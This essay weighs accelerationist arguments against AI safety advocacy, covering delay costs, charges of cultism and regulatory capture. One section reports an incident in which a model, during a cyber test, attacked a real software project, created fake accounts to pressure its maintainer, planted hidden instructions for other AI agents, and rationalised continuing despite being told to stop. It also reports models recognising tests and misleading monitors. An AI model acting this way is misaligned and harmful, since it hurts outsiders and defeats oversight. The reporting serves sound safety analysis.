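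Jones recognises that waiting for safer AI may be best. Houlden (2024) extended his model to include pauses, and some proved worthwhile under corrected code released in August 2025. Spending might also make AI safer without delaying it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a newer paper of his on how much to spend. He uses a value of $10 million per American life, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 to each American, or two and a half years' consumption.

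Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. The two are equivalent for a person who considers only her own chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his table suggests.

### Could faster growth be safer?

So far, waiting has cost lives through ordinary deaths and has hardly affected the chance of extinction from other causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that waiting can itself be dangerous. They call the danger of living with technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons, "state risk". If δ(*A*) is the yearly risk of catastrophe at technology level *A*, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances, the total risk is

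*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−*X*). Speed is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If people must pass through a stretch of technology with a 0.1% risk each year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5% if it takes them a century and 4.9% if it takes them 50 years.

Speeding up helps only if the world is safer afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it could be, because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their main example, risk rises while people are poor, then falls as they spend more on preventing catastrophe. If the risk today is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 per year. A one-year delay would therefore more than make up for the lost time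 if it lowered the risk from AI by even 0.1 percentage points.

The fear of losing control of AI is mostly about what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk", the risk that comes from introducing a new technology. Speed has no clear effect on this risk. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, the total risk stays the same. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because hurried developers skip tests, the total doubles. Good safety policy makes it more likely that speed helps, but doesn't guarantee it.

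The rest of the paper also gives accelerationists little support. Its main result concerns a balanced speed-up of all technology, whereas the AI exception concerns only one. It also assumes that governments trade off consumption and safety sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that some reactions to calls for heavy AI regulation, including Andreessen's manifesto, might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety. If that view is right, they write, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper". They argue for growth partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

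A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the research, doubted that wealth would make people careful. Even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The objection is serious because AI companies and governments also fear falling behind.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Supporters of faster progress have welcomed this result. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, used the paper's 2024 version to explain why faster may be safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), written for business readers, contrasted the 2025 version with the idea that slowing progress is the responsible response to risk. The result is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but few AI safety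 advocates want to do that.

### What the two sides dispute

The annual number of deaths is undisputed, and the largest disagreement is over the risk of extinction, which limits how much a delay can improve safety. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, a delay can lower it by at most one percentage point, so if AI would prevent every death, a delay of more than about 16 months could not save lives on balance. At 10%, the limit is about 13 years. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, a one-year delay would need to lower it by only about 0.04 percentage points to make up for the lives lost by waiting, because the AI would probably not have saved anyone.

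People who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether delay reduces it. Safety advocates expect researchers to use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail, such as driving work underground or into the military. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ends. He allows that calls for a pause might have good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

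Whether slowing AI costs lives also depends on competition between firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on the conditions of the race. A rule that slows every firm could therefore have different effects in different markets.

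The two sides also disagree about what a delay would hold up. If a pause exempts specialised medical AI, the only deaths to count against it are those that the paused systems alone could prevent. Barnett's objection that AI cannot be separated from the rest of progress implies that these are a large share of the deaths AI could prevent. Bostrom points out that if simpler AI produced a treatment for ageing first, far fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence.

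The death toll also depends on how long the delay lasts. By the simple calculation, a six-month pause that ended on time would cause at most about 30 million deaths, and fewer if developers caught up afterwards. Accelerationists fear that a temporary pause would become permanent, and they have some reason to, because PauseAI's proposal has no end date.

### Is causing a delay a form of killing?

Even if Andreessen is right that a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents, the people who asked for it would not necessarily be murderers. In law, murder generally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and campaigners for a pause do not want cancer patients to die. Andreessen's phrase "a form of murder" makes more sense as a moral claim that failing to hasten a cure is as bad as killing.

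Some philosophers come close to believing that failing to save a life is as bad as killing. In a 1975 essay on euthanasia, James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, finds the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men acted equally badly. But both men want the boy dead, so their case is a poor comparison for a regulator who slows AI. And if every failure to save a life were as bad as killing, an investor who funded a photo-sharing company instead of malaria nets would be as bad as a killer.

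Most people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. Philippa Foot illustrated this in the 1980s with a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may leave behind someone else who needs help, but may not run over a person trapped on the road.

Andreessen can reply that his charge is about obstruction. Someone who bans a cure not only fails to supply it but also stops others from supplying it. A person who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns comes much closer to killing than one who declines to swim out, and a government that banned a safe and effective cancer drug for no good reason would deserve severe blame.

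But it can be right to stop a rescuer who endangers others. The police may stop an ambulance from driving along a crowded pavement, even if the patient inside dies, because the pedestrians have not agreed to be run over. Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same problem with consent. A heart patient can agree to a dangerous operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on 8 billion people, including healthy children whose parents had refused.

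Safety advocates could also turn the accusation around. If causing deaths that show up only as statistics is murder, a company that raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point is responsible for 80 million deaths on average, more than occur worldwide in a year from all causes. Andreessen would answer that the company adds no such risk. But then he and safety advocates disagree about how dangerous AI is, and being wrong about that doesn't make someone a murderer.

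## Is AI caution a cult or a priesthood?

Andreessen says so many people disagree with him about the danger of AI partly because some of them have joined a cult. He made this claim in June 2023, four months before the manifesto, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. The essay makes two accusations that are easy to confuse. The first is that belief in an AI catastrophe is a religious faith that no evidence could shake. The second is that a small group claims special knowledge of AI in order to control everyone else. Either could be true without the other, since a cult may have no power and a group that seeks power may be right about the danger.

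### The apocalypse cult

Andreessen begins by saying that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, and that critics should judge arguments on their merits instead of just impugning motives. But he finds the fear of extinction so extreme that he also questions the motives behind it. He suspects that some AI developers exaggerate the danger to advertise the importance of their work, and quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says others are paid to worry. He also says that "AI risk" as a whole has become a cult, which he places in a Californian tradition that includes Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family.

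His evidence is a definition of millenarianism that he copied from Wikipedia, adding his own AI examples. Millenarians expect a fundamental transformation of society, here the arrival of AI. They think only dramatic events, such as bans on AI or air strikes on data centres, can change the world. They believe that after a great disaster or battle, a purified world will reward the devout.

The first part fits AI safety advocates, but it also fits Andreessen, who thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. The last part hardly fits, and he can make it work only by describing the disaster as the "AI apocalypse, or its prevention", which are opposites. Millenarians typically expect the faithful to survive the disaster and enjoy what follows, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including those who share their beliefs, so they want to prevent it.

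Some AI safety advocates also hope for a kind of paradise. The political scientist Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Expecting either extinction or eternal life from AI sounds religious, but that isn't an argument against either forecast.

Andreessen also warns that cults can turn violent. In March of that year, Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban. He was proposing that states use force, as they might to enforce an arms treaty, not that believers attack anyone. In April 2026, however, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), nobody was hurt, and police arrested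 a suspect outside OpenAI's offices. Whatever his motive, one man's attack is poor evidence about a movement and no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Can a program want anything?

Andreessen argues that belief in the danger rests on a "category error". In his view, evolution primed animals to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and will no more come alive than a toaster.

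He is right that nobody should assume a machine will hate people or fear death, but safety advocates' argument doesn't depend on that assumption. A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it picks actions according to whether they bring some result closer and tries another route when something blocks the first. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything about it. Developers now train AI agents to finish long tasks in this way, and safety advocates fear that an agent will finish one by means its owner would never have allowed.

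The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Andreessen that disasters can happen without anyone wanting them. The engineers who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down. Patel also mentioned the virologists in Wuhan, a weaker example because nobody has established that Covid began in their laboratory. He stressed that AI, unlike a toaster, could become more powerful than any human.

Another reply came from Point Nine, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits, including an infinitely patient tutor for every child, but objects to what he says next. The objection doesn't come from hostility to technology.

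### What would count as evidence?

Andreessen asked believers in AI risk what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He said the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" These are good questions, and some prominent advocates have answered them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why an AI would acquire alien aims, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a dialogue between two extraterrestrials, a story about an imaginary AI called Mink, and almost no experiments.

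The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is falsifiable in the strict sense, because people could build one and survive. But if the claim is true, nobody will be left to write up the result. Scientists who study the effects of a nuclear war face a similar problem, and they test the parts of the argument separately, such as how much soot a burning city produces and how crops respond to less sunlight. The argument about AI also has parts:

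- AI systems sometimes pursue a goal by means that people have forbidden.
- Training and instructions do not reliably stop them.
- The problem gets worse, or harder to detect, as systems become more capable.
- Some system eventually becomes so capable that people cannot stop it.

Researchers can test the first three on existing models, and the results do not always support the pessimists. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* also cautioned that such tests were "still nascent".

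The institute found much more worrying evidence by accident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under test, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

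*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted a malicious change to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

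Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scene offline. Models on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far, so the researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, when they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

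Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported carrying on, which they call a form of "motivated reasoning".

To see how common the behaviour was, they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

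| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

OpenAI's models got worse as they became more capable, from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 32% with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's later models improved on Mythos 5, but they also became better at recognising alignment tests, so their improvement is not evidence against the third part of the argument. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were safer or had only identified the test's purpose. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output stated that its tools were returning fabricated results.

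The July incident also refutes Andreessen's own position if he means that AI never pursues a plan its operators have not authorised. If he means only that AI has no feelings, he may be right, but nothing follows from that about what AI will do, so his reassurance would be the claim that nobody could falsify.

### From one attack to extinction

A failed attack on a software project is still very far from human extinction. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to hurt anyone or had any goal beyond the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably biased towards completing its assignment, and warn that their results may not apply outside hacking challenges.

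Serious incidents also seem to be rare. After four earlier cases in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe. Better precautions might have caught the attack in July. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring, and that tests should always be monitored.

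Monitoring may not be enough, however, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by the same excuses as the model. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents for this reason.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far such evidence should move a sceptic. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks behaviour like this was 90% likely to have appeared by now if the pessimists are right, and 50% likely if they are wrong, because clumsy but controllable systems would misbehave too. Her new odds are

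(1/9) × (0.9/0.5) = 0.2

which is a probability of about 17%. If she had started at 1%, she would now be at 1.8%. The numbers are invented, but evidence that both sides could have expected can't settle the matter for either of them. No experiment has yet tested the last part of the argument, that some system will become too capable to stop.

Safety advocates should lower their estimates of the risk if models keep becoming more capable and attacks like this one stay rare in tests that the models can't recognise as tests. Anyone who then refused to do so would deserve Andreessen's description.

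### Who decides what AI may say?

Andreessen's other accusation concerns power. He says that social media companies began by restricting content that almost everyone condemns, and that governments and activists then demanded more and more censorship. He accepts that every country bans some content, such as child pornography, but insists that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He thinks AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say will have more power than any previous censor. He ends by urging readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". Gordon (2023), who covered the essay for Fortune, highlighted Andreessen's claim that most people neither share the censors' ideology nor want them to win.

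The slippery slope is not inevitable, since many democracies have banned child pornography for decades without going on to ban ordinary political argument. Andreessen also confuses two groups. He assigns the term "AI safety" to people who fear extinction and "AI alignment" to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, but the first group was using "alignment" for its own problem years before ChatGPT appeared. A researcher can want to stop a model from attacking strangers' software without caring whether it tells offensive jokes.

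Even so, his worry applies to both groups. A method that makes an AI reliably do what its developers intend will work whatever they intend, so the better alignment gets, the more it matters who controls it. The Cosmos Institute describes more than a dozen meetings Anthropic has held with leaders from religious and other "wisdom traditions" to discuss moral questions about its models. Some guests received bound copies of Claude's constitution, which Anthropic says expresses and shapes the model's character, and several thought the design imitated scripture. The institute adds that every laboratory shapes its models' dispositions. Andreessen's remedy is competition among many models, including open-source ones, which would at least let users choose between models with different values.

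*AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, a personal essay from February 2026, divides the field into builders, who care about what AI can do, and priests, its term for safety advocates, who interpret what AI means and "who should be trusted to touch it". It grants that the priests sincerely believe AI could be catastrophic, but argues that this belief leads them to conclude that "someone must act as steward, mediator, and moral authority over its development". Safety then becomes "a claim to legitimacy", and slowing other people down and centralising control start to look like duties.

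This describes a real temptation, but the division does not hold up well, since Anthropic would be on both sides: it warns about AI and builds some of the most capable models in the world. Claiming special knowledge is also not suspicious in itself. Aircraft engineers do it whenever they ground a plane, and people accept their judgment because other engineers can check the evidence, whereas a priest's authority does not depend on such checks.

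By that standard, the investigation of Mythos 5 looks more like engineering. The institute published its methods and failure rates, including the results that favour newer models, and is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not determine the causes because they lacked information about how the models were trained. The companies that built the models have that information, so the charge of guarding secret knowledge fits them better than the researchers.

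### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel made an openly religious version of the charge about power in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, in which he described the Antichrist as a Luddite. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist rises to power before the end of the world. Gizmodo quotes Thiel as saying that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century this figure would have been "a Dr. Strangelove", a scientist doing evil, crazy science. For the present day, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose work he had once helped to fund.

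Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes Thiel's argument from recordings. Thiel expects the Antichrist to gain power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Saint Paul's letters. In Thiel's account, delivering that safety would require a world government that nobody could escape. He therefore calls Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". He sees the beginnings of such a system in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complains that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

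Without the theology, this is a reasonable political worry. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need enforcement in every country. Bostrom himself argued in 2019 that if a cheap invention could destroy civilisation, survival might require global governance and extremely thorough surveillance.

Thiel's description of his opponents is much less accurate. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, not all science, and he champions several others. Some of Bostrom's colleagues read his recent work on the timing of superintelligence as an argument for hurrying. A ban need not require a world government, either. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit chemical plants, and these countries still govern themselves. Policing AI would probably be more intrusive, because the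 same chips can train a dangerous model or do ordinary work. But the dispute is then about how much inspection people should accept, and Thiel is an awkward advocate for privacy. He co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that its technology could be a tool for the Antichrist.

Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* reports Yudkowsky's response that authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional belief. Thiel still repeated the lectures in Rome, near the Vatican, in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that he has co-written two essays on the theme for the religious journal First Things.

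If a religious style of argument discredits a position, Thiel has seriously weakened his own side's case. He predicts a global catastrophe, identifies its servants and offers no test that could prove him wrong. The essay *Burning Shore* argues that a wider movement is forming in Silicon Valley, "an explicitly eschatological accelerationism", meaning one concerned with the end of the world.

### A quarrel inside one faith

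Some outsiders think both camps are religious. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a December 2023 essay for The Economist, Farrell calls them feuding sects and "accidental by-products of science fiction". He traces both to 1993, when the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that ordinary human history would then end. The futurist Ray Kurzweil welcomed the prediction, expecting humans to become immortal and eventually merge into God, while Yudkowsky took it as a warning.

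Techno-optimism also has a religious precedent. Two centuries ago the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a council of 21 members to direct it. Friedrich Hayek later described how this "religion of the engineers" split into squabbling sects. Andreessen, who admires Hayek, wrote a manifesto that uses the words "we believe" 113 times, by Farrell's count.

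Farrell's main complaint is about which AI issues get attention. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, the main event dealt with extinction and AI's transformative promise, while people who wanted to discuss communities and power had to meet on the fringe. He has kept to this theme. RealClearBooks' *Reification & Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026) reports that his latest paper, written with Cosma Shalizi, begins with the influence of 1990s science fiction on debates about AI.

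In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. On this view, accelerationists and doomers both want a technological utopia but disagree about whether AI will bring it or kill everyone first. Torres calls their dispute a "clash of eschatologies", according to Religion News Service.

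The shared hopes are easy to document, since Yudkowsky wants immortality and admirers of e/acc compare it to extropianism. The common descent from eugenics explains much less, because many effective altruists joined to fight malaria and poverty. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan answers the comparison with religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if the word covers a community that works for a better world.

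The label is also loose enough to cover ordinary business. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* quotes Altman's remark that the best founders set out to build "something closer to a religion" and start a company because that is the easiest route.

Even a full account of where a belief came from would not show whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists thought his theory sounded too much like Genesis. They accepted it after radio astronomers detected the radiation left over from the early universe. Ideas from science fiction can also be right. Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and worked out the following year how a nuclear chain reaction might make such a bomb possible.

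The origins of a worry matter when people appeal to the number of experts who share it. If a hundred researchers are worried because they all read the same blog, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion. That is a fair reason to discount surveys of AI researchers somewhat, but not all of the worry goes back to Vinge. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might specify a machine's purpose badly and be unable to stop it in time.

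## Are calls for AI rules a bid for regulatory capture?

Accelerationists also suspect that some people who ask for AI rules are after money. Regulatory capture happens when firms gain control of the rules that should restrain them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such firms find respectable allies. In his example, Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays and argued publicly that such sales were wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they profited when legal sellers had to close for the day.

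Andreessen applied this model to AI in his June 2023 essay for a16z, using national Prohibition as his example. He calls the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the Bootleggers "cynical operators", and says the Bootleggers tend to win, gaining protection from competition or even a cartel. He also counts many individual researchers as Bootleggers, because he thinks anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably one. The same reasoning would make a cancer specialist's warnings about tobacco suspect because a hospital pays her.

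Andreessen's example of capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but Andreessen says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The assets of the four biggest did grow in dollars, from about $7.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $11.4 trillion at the end of 2023, a rise of nearly 60%. But the US economy grew by almost 90% over those years, before adjusting for inflation, so the banks shrank relative to it.

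Hardly anyone founded a new bank in the years after the law passed, a fact he could have emphasized more. But economists at the Federal Reserve attributed at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks to causes other than regulation, such as low interest rates. Rules can protect large firms, but Dodd-Frank is a weaker example of this than he claims.

### What the charge predicts

If large AI firms want rules in order to hold back competitors, we should expect them to favour rules that burden smaller rivals and oppose rules that burden themselves. Rules usually burden smaller rivals through fixed costs. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A law that exempts small companies removes this advantage.

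In 2025 most large AI firms asked for fewer rules. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield it from state AI laws, and Congress considered barring states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed that plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September, California adopted SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, while OpenAI had asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

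Half of the prediction holds, since most large firms resisted rules that would burden them. The evidence fits the other half poorly, because Anthropic, the one large firm that campaigned for SB 53, was backing a law that largely spared start-ups. Anthropic may still have gained something. It already published a safety plan, so the law required little new work from it and made its largest competitors publish plans too. Both a bootlegger and someone who sincerely wanted every large lab to have a safety plan would like that arrangement.

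### The leaked bill

A draft federal bill gives a better idea of what Anthropic asks for in private. The company had been circulating it among congressional offices when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Independent evaluators would examine the labs and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not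 depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress*, 2026).

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies competed in a similar way before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' mortgage bonds.

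The court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. It would have barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would have required a new act of Congress. That was an odd choice for Anthropic, because Amodei had compared the slowness of political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to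 say hello.

Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research, but that it reads as though Anthropic's business interests had won. This is the best evidence for the charge of capture, though it doesn't quite fit Andreessen's model, in which Bootleggers want the government to protect them from competitors. Anthropic seems to have wanted protection from the government itself. Hashim's explanation is that a "capricious executive branch" had already targeted the company.

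David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, criticized the same draft for the opposite fault. The draft classified any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

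Rough arithmetic supports him. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, needs about 7 million hours to do 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

However, Sacks's complaint and Bullock's partly conflict. If auditors compete to sell the cheapest and least demanding check, the audit won't cost a start-up much. A rule keeps out small competitors only if it is expensive to follow, and the safety advocates objected that labs could follow this one too cheaply.

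In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put proposals from earlier in the year into legislative language and left out newer ideas. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, and that Congress might treat a weak draft as the starting point for bargaining.

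### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much stricter rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- independent evaluators working inside the labs
- a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- limits on the pace of frontier development

The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei also suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. He moved away from the October draft's position on state laws and now wanted federal law to supplement them. He said a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect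 companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Sacks called this "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. The argument has some force against audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators, which cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, but little against the speed limit. The limit would most constrain whichever lab has the strongest model and wants to use it to build the next, and would hardly affect a start-up that adapts a small model for an insurance company.

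Much therefore depends on who the law covers. Amodei describes his proposal as *frontier* legislation, and Sacks had said in October that rules limited to true frontier companies could be reasonable. A high threshold for coverage would remove most of his objection. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because anyone can download some of them and customise them in ways that leave few guardrails. Exempting small models would protect competition but would not address that danger.

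A better argument for capture is that a slowdown that binds everyone could keep the leader of the race in front. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) had said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He had also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because cartels do that to raise prices.

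Amodei was asking for something close to what Andreessen had warned about. That alone does not make it a bad idea. Fishing quotas also limit what competitors may produce, and governments impose them to prevent overfishing. Whether a quota on AI progress would serve the public or just protect established AI companies depends mainly on how dangerous unrestrained progress is.

Amodei's precedent for resident evaluators is the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, and banking is also the industry in Andreessen's example. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who spend every day with a lab's employees could become too deferential as well, so someone else would need to check their work.

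Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that in September Sacks told the labs to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted to hold AI companies accountable through product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm from defective products, rather than through a system of government approvals. Slowing down voluntarily is a fair test of the labs' sincerity, and Anthropic has partly met it by delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But a less careful lab may overtake one that waits much longer alone.

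Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. But a firm worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient.

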